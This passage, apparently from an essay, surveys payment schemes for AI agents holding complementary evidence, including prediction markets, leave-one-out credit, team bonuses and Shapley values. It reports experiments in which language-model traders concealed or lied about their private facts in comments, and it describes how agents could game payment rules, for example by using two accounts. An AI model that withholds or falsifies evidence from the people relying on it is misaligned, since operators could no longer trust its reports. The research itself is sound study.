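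If this holds, forecasts that nearly agree are also nearly accurate. When the average squared gap between the two forecasts is at most 4ε, the average squared error of each is at most 10ε^(1/3). The proof divides the range from 0 to 100% into short intervals. Because the forecasts are close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's forecast is in. Once told the interval, the outsider would learn little more from Alice's exact signal, since it can only move the outsider's forecast within that interval. By the substitutes condition, the signal is worth no more to Bob than to the outsider. Learning all of Alice's evidence would therefore barely change Bob's forecast, so it must already be close to the truth.

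The bound is loose. To guarantee a typical error of 10 percentage points, the typical gap between the forecasts has to be less than a hundredth of a point. But Frongillo and colleagues also show that, under the same condition, a much simpler exchange of probabilities is enough. If each agent sends its first forecast, rounded to the nearest percentage point, each typically ends up within one point of the fully informed forecast.

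Weak substitutes, which compare only whole signals, do not give this guarantee. In the example Frongillo and colleagues use, both agents see the same coin flip, and each also sees a private bit. The two bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and differ 90% of the time if it lands tails. The agents must predict whether the bits differ.

Both agents report 10% after heads and 90% after tails. Repeating these numbers will not change either agent's report, although sharing their bits would settle the question. By the log score, one agent's whole signal is worth 0.53 bits and the other's adds 0.47, so the signals count as weak substitutes. Most of that first value comes from the coin, which both agents already know about. Once the coin is common knowledge, the remaining problem is an XOR problem. This is more dangerous than two agents stuck at 50%, because each would take the other's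 90% as confirmation, and a debate that stops at consensus would end before they shared their bits.

### Three AI traders, four levels of difficulty

Galanis tested whether language models can pool evidence through prices when theory predicts that they should. Three AI traders took turns in a market with the log score, trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three facts about the company's sales in different countries, each equally likely to be Yes or No. The traders knew the rule linking the facts to the answer, and who had been told which facts.

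In the first three versions, each trader knew one fact. In the fourth, each trader knew the facts that the other two positions were named for, but not the fact that its own position was named for. The table shows what the price would be after each of the first three turns if all traders were honest and reasoned perfectly. It also shows the median probability assigned to the correct answer in the real markets.

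| Version | Answer is Yes if | Actual facts | Ideal prices | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The hard version has the same structure as the outage that happens only if all three servers are down. The very hard version adapts a logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. Each trader sees two Yeses and can't tell whether there is a third, so the first trader sets the price at 0.5. Everyone can now rule out that it saw two Nos, because it would then have known that the answer was No and set the price at 0.

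The second trader also leaves the price at 0.5, and the third trader has to work out why. If the third fact were No, the second trader would have seen one Yes and one No. It would also have known from the first price that the first trader had seen at least one Yes, which had to be the second fact because the third was No. With exactly two facts being Yes, it would have moved the price to 1. Since it didn't, the third fact must be Yes and the answer No. A trader can learn this from the unchanged price only by considering what would have changed it.

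Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models arranged in twelve teams. The median across all markets was 0.91. A few markets put almost all the probability on the wrong answer, which made the average much worse than the median. More capable teams had fewer of these failures, but their typical market was no better.

All four securities are separable, so the markets should have reached the right answer. Ostrovsky's theorem assumes endless trading and these markets had only three, six or nine turns, but three would have been enough for honest traders who reasoned well. Strategic delay can't fully explain the failure either. Traders in three-turn markets had one turn each, so they had nothing to gain from hiding their information, yet those markets did no better or worse than longer ones. Arithmetic errors are also less likely because each prompt listed how far various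 trades would move the price. Most plausibly, the models failed to work out what the others' trades implied. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

Letting the traders post public comments made no measurable difference to accuracy, though the experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect on the average error. This is striking in the very hard version, where one truthful comment from either of the other traders would have supplied the missing fact. In theory, comments should make no difference because rational traders pool all their information anyway, but these traders had not, so comments could have helped.

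The messages suggest why they didn't. The traders concealed information without a coherent plan for profiting from it. They wrote an average of 83.5 words in private notes and 40 in public comments, and another model judged whether each comment revealed, withheld or lied about the trader's fact. Traders were most guarded in the first round and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market. This was true even in round 6 of a nine-round market, when the trader commenting still had another turn. The first two traders barely opened up on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

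Galanis also told some agents to maximize their earnings over the whole market and others to consider only the current round. This had no detectable effect on accuracy. That result is informative for the very hard version, but in the hard version the experiment couldn't have reliably detected an effect even if it had completely corrected the typical error. The starting price had no effect on average, though it did affect the worst markets in the very hard version. In another 1,728 markets, the agents first read a summary of the earlier findings. These markets were no more accurate, and the agents in them concealed more.

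The payments also poorly reflected what each trader had contributed. With ideal trading, the first, second and third traders would have gained £9, £14 and £52 on average. In the experiment, the first lost about £58, the second lost about £100 and the third gained about £20. Much of what a trader earned therefore depended on its turn in the order and on whether the others understood its trades.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison below is with the four most capable teams from January. A market counts as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

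| Version | January, top four teams | April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, the stronger models mainly changed how the markets failed. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of markets were confidently wrong and 37.6% ended near 0.5. In April, those shares were 10.4% and 66.0%. This is safer for anyone who relies on the price, but the price still doesn't reflect the answer that the traders' combined evidence supports.

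### Combining signals and combining forecasts

A model can do much better when it sees the evidence directly. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on an XOR pair, in which one signual was a fair coin and the other was the XOR of that coin and the bit to be predicted. When the model saw only one signal, it gave each outcome 50%, so each signal alone was worth exactly zero. When a single instance saw both, its forecasts were worth 0.621 nats, about 90% of the maximum possible 0.693 nats (one bit).

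Qian also tried combining the separate forecasts by multiplying the probabilities they gave to each outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This method is correct when the outcomes start out equally likely and the signals are connected only through the event. For example, if two sensors with independent errors each give a 70% probability of a fault, the products are 0.49 for a fault and 0.09 for no fault, which rescale to an 84% probability of a fault. In the XOR pair, the method multiplied 50% by 50% for both outcomes and returned 50%, a gain of 0.000 nats.

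The information is lost when each agent turns its signal into a probability, and no formula that uses only the forecasts can recover it. Both forecasts are 50% whatever the bits are, so any such formula gives the same output in every case. This applies to averages, weighted votes and trained models that combine verifier scores.

Qian's result shows that the model could combine the two signals, but it doesn't show that two agents would have shared them. In Galanis's markets, the traders had to infer the signals from prices or get them from comments, and often did neither. The experiments suggest that getting agents to pass on their evidence is better than hoping they will reconstruct it from each other's numbers.

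### Paying for the evidence itself

Conitzer proposes that agents report everything they know and the operator compute the forecast. In one version, the operator adds the reports one at a time and pays each agent for how much its report changes the forecast's score. This solves the communication problem in the XOR pair, but the second agent still earns the full value, so the first earns nothing and has no positive reason to report.

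The scheme also requires the operator to turn arbitrary statements into probabilities. Conitzer's example is a remark that a candidate's staff seem motivated and inspired. He found it hard to imagine a mechanism that could take such statements as input, and thought a strict version of the scheme was probably impractical. Language models now make the scheme more realistic because they can read such a statement and revise a forecast.

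Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) proposed paying for rationales, the reasons behind a forecast, instead of the forecast itself. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as dealing with forecasters who draw on overlapping sources. Their beliefs alone don't show which information is shared and which is new. For example, when two agents each report a 70% chance of a fault, the right combined forecast is 84% if they read independent sensors but 70% if they read the same one. Rationales reveal whether the sensor was the same. They could also reveal an XOR bit, if the agent sees a reason to mention a fact that didn't change its own forecast.

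Hossain and colleagues let traders submit a forecast, evidence or both. Their market uses the log score multiplied by a number β, called the liquidity parameter, which sets the size of the stakes. As good evidence accumulates, β falls. A trader's payment is

β_new × log q_new − β_old × log q_old,

where q_old and q_new are the probabilities that the previous forecast and the trader's own gave to what actually happened. The log of a probability is never positive, so a smaller β brings the score closer to zero, and the trader whose evidence lowered β keeps the difference.

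Suppose β starts at 100 in the connector case, with logarithms to base 2. Alice submits the customer's order and leaves the forecast at 50%. If her evidence lowers β to 90, her payment is −90 + 100 = 10, whatever the outcome. Bob then compares the order with the delivery and moves the forecast to certainty, which earns him 90. The total is still 100. The operator's total payment is limited, as in ordinary sequential scoring. The limit here is the starting β times log n, where n is the number of possible answers.

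On average, a trader's payment has two parts. The first rewards the improvement in the forecast, as in ordinary sequential scoring. The second is the fall in β multiplied by the uncertainty that remains in the trader's forecast, so evidence earns more when the trader is less certain of the answer. A trader who is already certain earns nothing extra for evidence and is indifferent to submitting it. In the example, Bob would earn 90 whether or not he handed over the delivery record.

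Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader does best to report its true belief and all its evidence if the outcome becomes known independently of the market. The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence without spending money or effort to get it. It also compares only what a trader could submit in a single turn, so it doesn't rule out that a trader with several turns would gain by waiting for others to disclose complementary evidence.

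The market can also settle questions that have no observable outcome, such as which language model is better at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and the market closes once it has a set number of them. A lottery that favors the models with more correct answers then picks the winner. This gives traders a reason to withhold questions that would hurt the model they have bet on. The designer weakens that incentive by making the lottery less sensitive to the evidence, which makes full disclosure optimal up to a small error.

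This protection greatly weakens the lottery's reward for accuracy. Suppose one trader holds 10% of the evidence and the designer wants to limit its influence on the resolution probabilities to a total of 0.05. Under Hossain and colleagues' formula, the lottery must be so flat that, with two models, one that answers every question correctly beats one that answers none correctly only 62% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can ignore the lottery and look at the collected evidence directly.

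Whether the market can reward a fact like the customer's order depends on how it measures quality. For questions with a known outcome, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge that makes a forecast before and after seeing each new piece of evidence. The quality of the piece is the distance between the two forecasts. An irrelevant or duplicate piece shouldn't change the forecast, so it earns nothing. But the order doesn't change the forecast either, because the chance of a wrong delivery is still 50%. The measure can't distinguish Alice's evidence from irrelevant evidence, so β stays at 100 and she earns nothing. When the delivery record arrives, Bob gets the whole $100, because the market adds up quality as evidence comes in and doesn't revise the value of earlier pieces.

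The measure for comparing language models has the same limitation. It scores each question by dividing the number of models that get it wrong by the number that get it right, then adds up the scores. A question that all the models get right, or all get wrong, scores zero, even if it would be informative in combination with another question.

However, the proofs hold for any quality score that is never negative and never falls as evidence accumulates, not just for these measures. For instance, an operator could list the facts that the answer depends on and give credit for each one that an agent supplies and the judge verifies. Alice would earn something for the order as soon as she submitted it. But the operator would need to know in advance which facts matter, and would reward her for the order even if nobody found out what had arrived.

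## Paying for what an agent's absence would cost, and paying the whole team

An operator who waits until all the evidence is in doesn't need to know in advance which facts matter. The operator can remove one agent's evidence, see how much worse the forecast becomes, and pay that agent the difference. Under this rule, called leave-one-out credit, agent i in a team N receives v(N) − v(N without i), where v is the value of the forecast. The customer's order didn't change the forecast when Alice submitted it, but Bob's delivery record would be useless without it, so Alice now gets the full value of the answer.

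Bob also gets the full value of the answer, so the rule gives out twice what the answer is worth. It also gives too much in the AND pair, where each agent gets 0.500 bits, or 1.0 in total, for evidence worth 0.811. The rule gives too little when two agents hold the same decisive fact. The team could do without either one, so both get nothing.

The table compares leave-one-out credit with paying each agent what its evidence would be worth alone. All values are in bits.

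| Pair | Total if paid for value alone | Value of both signals | Total leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AND pair | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two 70% sensors | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Same decisive fact twice | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An operator who pays for each piece of complementary evidence according to its value on its own pays too little. If the operator instead pays each agent for what its evidence adds to everyone else's, the payments come to more in total than the answer is worth.

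The second half of this always holds. If the agents join one at a time, in any order, the amounts they add sum to exactly v(N). With complements, no agent adds more on arrival than it would by joining last. Leave-one-out credit pays every agent as if it had joined last, so the total is at least v(N). With substitutes, no agent adds less on arrival than it would by joining last, so the total is at most v(N).

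The excess can be large or modest. If the event is that an odd number of n fair bits equal 1, every bit is indispensable and the operator pays n times the value. If the event is that n servers are all down, the total payment is 1.38 times the value with three servers and approaches twice the value as n grows.

### Reporting evidence to the operator

Conitzer offers leave-one-out credit as another way to pay agents for their evidence, and calls it the pivotal mechanism. The operator computes one forecast from all the reports and another without agent i's, then pays agent i the first forecast's score minus the second's. This follows the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms of auction theory, which base payments on the difference each participant's presence makes.

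An agent can't affect the forecast that leaves it out, so it can raise its pay only by improving the forecast that includes everyone. If the others report honestly, its best choice is to do the same, even if it has already seen all their evidence. Sequential scoring lacks this property. If Alice reports first and knows Bob's bit, she can submit both bits and take the whole reward. Under the pivotal mechanism, she gains nothing by submitting Bob's bit because he submits it anyway.

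All of this holds whether the signals are substitutes or complements. The weakness with complements is the cost, and the AND pair shows where it arises. These are the payments when both agents report which of their servers are down, with the improvement in the forecast's score for comparison.

| Servers | Probability | Payments | Total | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 1/4 | 1 to each agent | 2 | 2 |
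| One up | 1/2 | 1 to the agent whose server is up | 1 | 0.415 |
| Both up | 1/4 | 0 to each agent | 0 | 0.415 |
| Average | | 0.5 to each agent | 1.0 | 0.811 |

When both servers are up, either report alone rules out an outage, so the operator pays neither agent even though it gets a certain answer. The operator overpays when only one server is up. The report that the other server is down raises the forecast of an outage to 50%, so the agent reporting the working server earns a full bit for lowering it to zero.

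Conitzer also shows that this is the only rule that meets two reasonable requirements. First, if nobody else reports anything, an agent should earn what its evidence adds to the prior. Second, an agent who is the only one to report two facts should earn the sum of what it would earn for reporting one of them alone and what it would earn for reporting the other when someone else has supplied the first. In the connector case, an agent who reports both facts earns 1 bit. Reporting the order alone earns 0, so reporting the delivery when someone else has supplied the order must earn 1. The same reasoning gives 1 bit for the order when someone else has supplied the delivery. Any rule that pays only 1 bit in total when two agents each report one fact therefore breaks one of the requirements.

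The operator can recover the excess with a fixed charge. Conitzer points out that adding any amount to an agent's payment doesn't change its incentives, as long as the amount doesn't depend on that agent's own report. If each connector agent is charged half a bit regardless of what it reports, each ends up with half a bit when both report, and the total is right. But if either fails to report, both lose half a bit. This only works for agents that can bear losses and agree to the terms in advance.

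Agents can also manipulate the rule. Suppose Carol has a copy of the customer's order. If she and Alice both submit it, neither is indispensable and only Bob gets paid. If Carol withholds her copy, Alice earns a full bit, which the two of them can share. An agent with two accounts that knows the answer to a yes-or-no question can submit a random bit from one account and the XOR of that bit and the answer from the other. If the operator accepts reports in this form, the agent collects 2 bits for evidence worth 1, because each submission is useless without the other.

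Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either. If both connector agents name the wrong type, their reports still correctly show whether the order and the delivery match, so both earn a full bit for false evidence.

### Evidence that loses value with time

Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021) arrive at leave-one-out credit in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, but they start from a different problem. Ordinary prediction markets reward whoever brings a piece of information first, even if someone else would have brought it seconds later. For example, people attend tennis matches to send back scores before the broadcast reaches other bettors. In one of the paper's examples, several agents can find the same decisive fact, and each agent's chance of finding it rises in proportion to its spending. The agents then spend the entire value of the answer on racing to be first.

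Their first remedy collects all reports by a deadline and pays each agent as if it had been the last to report. The second handles evidence that loses value over time. The operator keeps a running forecast based on all the reports and, for each agent, another that leaves out that agent's report. The agent is paid the difference between the two forecasts' scores, weighted by how much information is worth at each moment and added up over time.

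Suppose a correct answer in the connector case is worth $10 for each of the next ten days. Alice reports at the end of day 2 and Bob at the end of day 6. The answer needs both reports, so it is available only for the last four days, and each agent gets $40. If Alice had waited until the end of day 8, both would have got $20. An agent can't expect to earn more by delaying, as long as the others don't change their timing in response, because extra evidence never lowers the expected score in the meantime. Under sequential scoring, by contrast, agents with complementary evidence have a reason to wait.

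Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that both remedies have an equilibrium in which agents report honestly and put in the effort that maximizes the value of the information minus its cost. In the second, they also report as soon as they have their evidence. The result compares only strategies in which all agents behave alike. It holds because, with everyone else's behavior fixed, an agent's pay rises by exactly as much as the total value does, so the agent weighs its effort just as the operator would. The operator doesn't have to know how reliable the evidence is or what it costs to find. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that a standard VCG mechanism would need each agent's effort cost, which agents never reveal here.

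The proof assumes that signals are equally informative and independent once the outcome is fixed. Such signals aren't always substitutes. For an event with a 2% prior and signals that are right 80% of the time, the third report adds the most under the quadratic score, and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee doesn't cover the XOR or AND pair. In the proposed mechanism, each agent reports how likely its signal would be under each outcome, and the operator multiplies these likelihoods. This fails on the XOR pair just as multiplying separate forecasts did, so nobody gets paid. In the AND pair, when both agents report that a server is down, the forecast rises to only 75%, even though an outage is certain. To use these payments for complements, an operator has to read the evidence and work out the forecasts itself, as in Conitzer's mechanism.

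### One reward for the whole team

A shared reward is simpler, since the operator only has to score the final result and pay every member the full amount. Under this rule, which Conitzer also considers, honesty is again an agent's best response to honest teammates, because everyone wants the best possible pooled forecast.

In the XOR pair, a shared reward gives each agent the same amount as leave-one-out credit, because the whole result depends on each agent. In the AND pair, it gives each agent 0.811 bits, for a total of 1.62. Agents who contribute nothing also get the shared reward, so if eight idle agents join the XOR pair, the total rises to 10 bits, while the total under leave-one-out credit stays at 2.

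The extra money paid under a shared reward buys no extra effort. An AND agent that ignores its server still collects 0.311 bits from its partner's work, so checking the server raises its pay by 0.500 bits, which equals its leave-one-out credit. The two rules differ only by an amount the agent can't influence. The main advantage of a shared reward is that the operator never has to estimate what would have happened without each agent. That estimate becomes important when the credit is used as a training signal.

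An operator who can't afford the full reward for everyone may instead divide the value of the result equally among the agents. With two agents, each then receives only half of the value its work adds. In the AND pair, checking the second server adds 0.500 bits to the team's result but only 0.250 bits to the agent's own pay. If a check costs 0.35, the agent prefers to skip it and rely on its partner's work.

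Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that such free riding gives an outside principal the special role of running payment schemes that don't balance the budget. This gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they produce.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that when effort and output vary smoothly, no way of dividing the output makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. At that level, a member who slacks off slightly saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. Nobody can tell who slacked off, so deterring every member requires each one's pay to fall by at least that loss. With n members, total pay would have to fall by at least n times the loss, but under a balanced budget it falls only by the loss itself.

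A threshold bonus solves the problem by giving every member a fixed sum, larger than its cost of effort, if the team reaches the efficient output, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses can add up to less than the output is worth, so an operator needn't pay n times the value to motivate n agents. But the operator must keep the money even when the team narrowly misses the target, and a partnership can't commit to that if its members must divide whatever they produce.

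Strict complements can avoid Holmstrom's problem because the result acts like a threshold. Legros and Matthews, in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, show that many partnerships can be fully efficient when members choose from a finite list of actions, as can some where extra work by one member is useless without matching work by the others. The connector agents are an example. If the lookups cost 0.6 and 0.3 and the answer is worth 1, shares of 0.65 and 0.35 give each agent a reason to look when the other does. The budget balances, but the operator has to know the costs to choose the shares.

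Measuring several aspects of the output can also help, because different kinds of slacking affect them differently. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for efficient effort with a balanced budget and no fines. If each agent chooses a single level of effort, a team of two generally needs three separate measures, and a larger team needs two.

### The equilibrium in which nobody looks

All these results show that a good equilibrium exists, but agents may settle into a different one. In the XOR pair, suppose a lookup costs 0.3 bits and the operator uses leave-one-out credit or a shared reward. The table gives Alice's net earnings first and Bob's second.

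| | Bob looks | Bob doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Alice looks | 0.7, 0.7 | −0.3, 0 |
| Alice doesn't look | 0, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best to look if the other does and to stay idle otherwise, since looking alone earns −c for any lookup cost c between 0 and 1. Both agents staying idle is therefore also an equilibrium.

Alice will look only if she thinks Bob is at least 30% likely to look. This requirement is harder to meet in a larger team. With ten indispensable agents who act independently, each has to think every other agent is at least 87% likely to look. Doubling the reward lowers this threshold to about 81%.

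The AND pair is less fragile because one signal has some value alone. If a check costs less than 0.311 bits, an agent will check even if its partner is idle, and the partner will then check too. Between 0.311 and 0.500, both checking and neither checking are equilibria. At a cost of 0.45, the equilibrium in which both check is wasteful. Each agent earns 0.05 after costs, but the two checks cost 0.9 in total and the evidence is worth only 0.811.

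### Paying agents unequally

*Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) works out how much an operator should pay agents when the operator sees only whether a project succeeded. In its two-agent example, each agent's task succeeds with probability 3/4 if the agent makes an effort and 1/4 if it doesn't. Effort costs an agent 1. Agents receive a bonus if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

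Under the AND technology, the project succeeds only if both tasks do. One agent's effort raises the chance of success by 3/8 if the other is working, but by only 1/8 if the other is idle. The bonus needed to motivate an agent is therefore 8/3 in the first case and 8 in the second. The operator hires both agents if success is worth more than 6 to it and neither if success is worth less, so it never hires just one. If it could control effort directly, it would have both agents work once success was worth at least 4.

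Under the OR technology, one successful task is enough. The operator hires one agent once success is worth about 5.8 and the second only once it is worth about 42.7, because the second agent adds little to the chance of success and so needs a large bonus to make its effort worthwhile.

Hidden effort does more damage when agents' contributions are complements than when they are substitutes. In the AND example, total welfare under direct control can be up to 3.7 times as high as when effort is hidden, compared with about 1.5 times in the OR example. The AND ratio grows without limit as the team gets larger. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial agency*, find that the operator's possible loss of profit from hidden effort is also unlimited with complements, but at most proportional to the number of agents with substitutes. They conclude that monitoring effort may be especially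 worthwhile with complements.

These calculations assume that the agents will follow whichever equilibrium the operator suggests. With bonuses of 8/3 under the AND technology, neither of two idle agents has a reason to start working alone, because doing so would raise its expected pay by only a third of the cost of its effort. To rule out this outcome, the operator can pay one agent slightly more than 8, so that it works whatever the other does. The other agent then knows its partner will work, so a bonus slightly above 8/3 is enough. By this calculation, success has to be worth 12 rather than 6 before the operator hires them both.

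*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) presents the general form of this solution, first published in 2004. For example, three identical agents might each have a task that always succeeds with effort and succeeds half the time without it. Effort costs each agent 1, and the project needs all three tasks to succeed. The cheapest bonuses that make full effort the only equilibrium are 8, 4 and 2, or just above, even though the agents are identical. The first agent's bonus is enough to make it work even if the others don't, the second's is enough if the first works, and the third's is enough only if both others work.

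Equal bonuses of 8 would also work but would cost 24 instead of 14. Tiny differences between agents can determine who gets the most. With effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the best bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. Winter shows that such inequality is optimal for otherwise identical agents exactly when the effect of one agent's effort rises with the number of others working. If the agents can coordinate their choices as a group, equal bonuses of 2 are enough. *Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama, 2025) also describes a setting with complements in which incentives and equal pay no longer conflict.

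Unequal bonuses don't solve the XOR pair's incentive problem. They work in Winter's model because idle agents sometimes succeed by luck, which gives a lone worker some chance of a bonus. With two agents, the first bonus is about 11 if an idle agent's task succeeds 10% of the time, and about 101 if it succeeds 1% of the time. If it never succeeds, as in the XOR pair, no bonus is large enough.

An operator who can verify a lookup, perhaps from a log of the agent's searches, can pay for the lookup instead. Babaioff and colleagues observe that covering the cost of effort is enough when the effort is visible. If the two lookups cost 0.3 bits each, the operator would pay 0.6 bits, or slightly more, for evidence worth 1 bit, and neither agent would depend on the other. However, a log may show that an agent opened a document but not that it read it carefully.

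### Looking in turn

The operator can also remove the bad equilibrium by having agents work one after another in full view and dividing the credit only at the end. Suppose each lookup in the XOR pair costs 0.3 and the agents agree to split the reward equally if the team gets the answer. Once Alice has posted the customer's order, Bob will look up the delivery, because doing so raises his reward from zero to 0.5. Alice would never start under sequential scoring, but here she can foresee Bob's choice, so she looks up the order, since she nets 0.2 if she does and nobody earns anything if she doesn't. The operator pays exactly what the answer is worth.

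*Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production* (Winter, 2024) analyzes larger teams whose members see what earlier members did. With the same three agents as before, the last needs a bonus of 2 to work after seeing the others work. The second knows that if it shirks, the third will too, so a bonus of 4/3 is enough. If the first shirks, both others will too, so it needs only 8/7. The total is about 4.5, compared with 14 when the agents act at the same time. *Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) uses similar reasoning to explain why a company might move its workers from private offices to open rooms.

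Visibility doesn't help in this way with substitutes. In one of Winter's examples, the first agent to work raises the chance of success by 1/3, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. Every agent needs a bonus of 12 times its effort cost, whether or not it can see the others, because the others' work only makes an agent's own work less useful.

This chain of reasoning can fail if the agents are unreliable. Suppose ten indispensable agents share a reward of 1 equally, and each lookup costs 0.07. If each agent has a 5% chance of failing even when it tries, the chance that the other nine all succeed is about 63%. The first agent's expected reward is therefore at most 0.063, which is less than the cost of its lookup, so it doesn't start.

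Agents who can see each other's findings can also save effort. In the AND pair, suppose a check costs 0.35 bits, the operator uses leave-one-out credit, and Alice checks first. If she finds her server up, there can be no outage and Bob doesn't need to check. If she finds it down, his check is worth a full bit. The team gets the same 0.811 bits of information, but the average cost of checking falls from 0.70 bits to 0.525. After costs, Alice earns 0.108 bits on average and Bob earns 0.325. Both would rather go second, so the operator has to set the order.

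## Averaging an agent's contribution over every order: the Shapley value

Agents with complementary evidence each earn more by reporting last, so an operator who fixes the order also decides who gets most of the money. The operator can avoid this by calculating what each agent would earn under sequential scoring in every possible order and paying it the average. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

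In the XOR pair, each agent earns the full bit in one of the two orders, so each gets half a bit. Each agent in the AND pair gets 0.406 bits, the average of 0.311 and 0.500, and the two sensors get 0.109 bits each. As under sequential scoring, the payments add up to the value of the combined evidence.

For agent i in a team N of n agents, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

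where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The agents can arrive in n! orders. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of these, the members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after, so the first bracket is the share of orders in which i joins exactly the group S.

The Shapley formula gives the same total weight, 1/n, to each size of group that the agent could join (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*). Leave-one-out credit puts all the weight on the largest group, and paying an agent for what its evidence is worth by itself puts all the weight on the empty group.

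### Why this formula

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value meets:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the value of the whole team, v(N).
- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team's value is the sum of two separate values, such as those of two questions, each agent's payment is the sum of its payments for the two.

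A short calculation shows why no other payment rule satisfies the axioms. Each group of agents has a "dividend", the part of its value that no smaller group inside it accounts for. In the AND pair, each agent alone has a dividend of 0.311 bits and the pair has one of 0.189, for a total of 0.811. Each dividend can be treated as a separate value to be divided. Agents outside the group add nothing to it, and agents inside are interchangeable, so the first three axioms require the members to share it equally. Additivity then requires each agent's payment to be the sum of its shares, so each AND agent gets 0.311 plus half of 0.189.

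The Shapley value thus splits each gain from combining evidence equally among the agents whose evidence it requires. The split does not depend on the resources each agent used to find its evidence.

### An order, a delivery and a spare copy

Suppose Alice knows which connector the customer ordered, and both Bob and Carol have the record of what arrived. The answer is worth 1 and needs the order and one copy of the delivery record. The six orders give these payments:

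| Order of arrival | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Alice completes the answer unless she arrives first. Bob completes it only if he arrives straight after Alice and before Carol.

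Leave-one-out credit would give Alice 1 and the others nothing, since the team can do without either copy of the record. But the team needs at least one copy, so the Shapley value gives Bob and Carol a combined 1/3. This is less than the 1/2 Bob would get if Carol weren't there. The second copy adds nothing to the answer, yet it shifts 1/6 of the answer's value to Alice.

### Paying for forecasts

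Conitzer turns the Shapley value into a payment rule for forecasts. The agents report their evidence at the same time, and the operator works out the forecast that each subset of the reports supports. Once the outcome is known, the operator scores these forecasts, calculates what each agent would have earned in every order, and pays each agent its average. The payments for the AND pair, in bits, are as follows.

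| Servers | Probability | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Alice's up | 1/4 | 0.708 | −0.292 | 0.415 |
| Only Bob's up | 1/4 | −0.292 | 0.708 | 0.415 |
| Both up | 1/4 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.415 |
| Average | | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.811 |

An honest agent can end up owing money, as under sequential scoring. An agent whose server is down loses 0.292 bits if the other server is up, but before it hears about the other server, its expected gain is 0.354 bits.

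Honest reporting is an agent's best choice if the others are honest and it doesn't know what they have found. This is true for each order, as it is under sequential scoring with one turn each, so it is also true when the agent's reward is averaged over every order.

An agent that does know the others' evidence may want to report it too, which is another weakness shared with sequential scoring. If Alice submits Bob's delivery record along with the order, she gets the full bit whether she is scored first or second, and Bob gets nothing.

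To calculate v(S) for every subset, the operator also needs the probability of every combination of evidence and outcome, which requires knowing how the agents get their evidence. Conitzer illustrates this with an agent that sometimes gets proof that an event will happen. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. If it is faulty, an inspection finds proof half the time, and if it is sound, the inspection finds nothing. When the agent finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the operator treats the report as empty and keeps the forecast at 1/2, it scores the agent on a forecast the agent doesn't believe, and the guarantee of honesty no longer applies. Conitzer's remedy is to include what each agent finds in the description of the possible states of the world.

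Since nobody has such a complete model for most real questions, Conitzer suggests dividing the work. "Information agents" report facts in ordinary language, and "probability agents", such as retired campaign managers, say how much each fact changes the forecast. The probability agents trade in their own market and earn money for improving the forecast. Conitzer works out this design for a single order, where n information agents require n + 1 forecasts. Averaging over all orders requires a forecast for every subset of the information agents. People would struggle to make all these forecasts because they can't forget a fact once they have heard it, but an operator can start a language model afresh for each subset.

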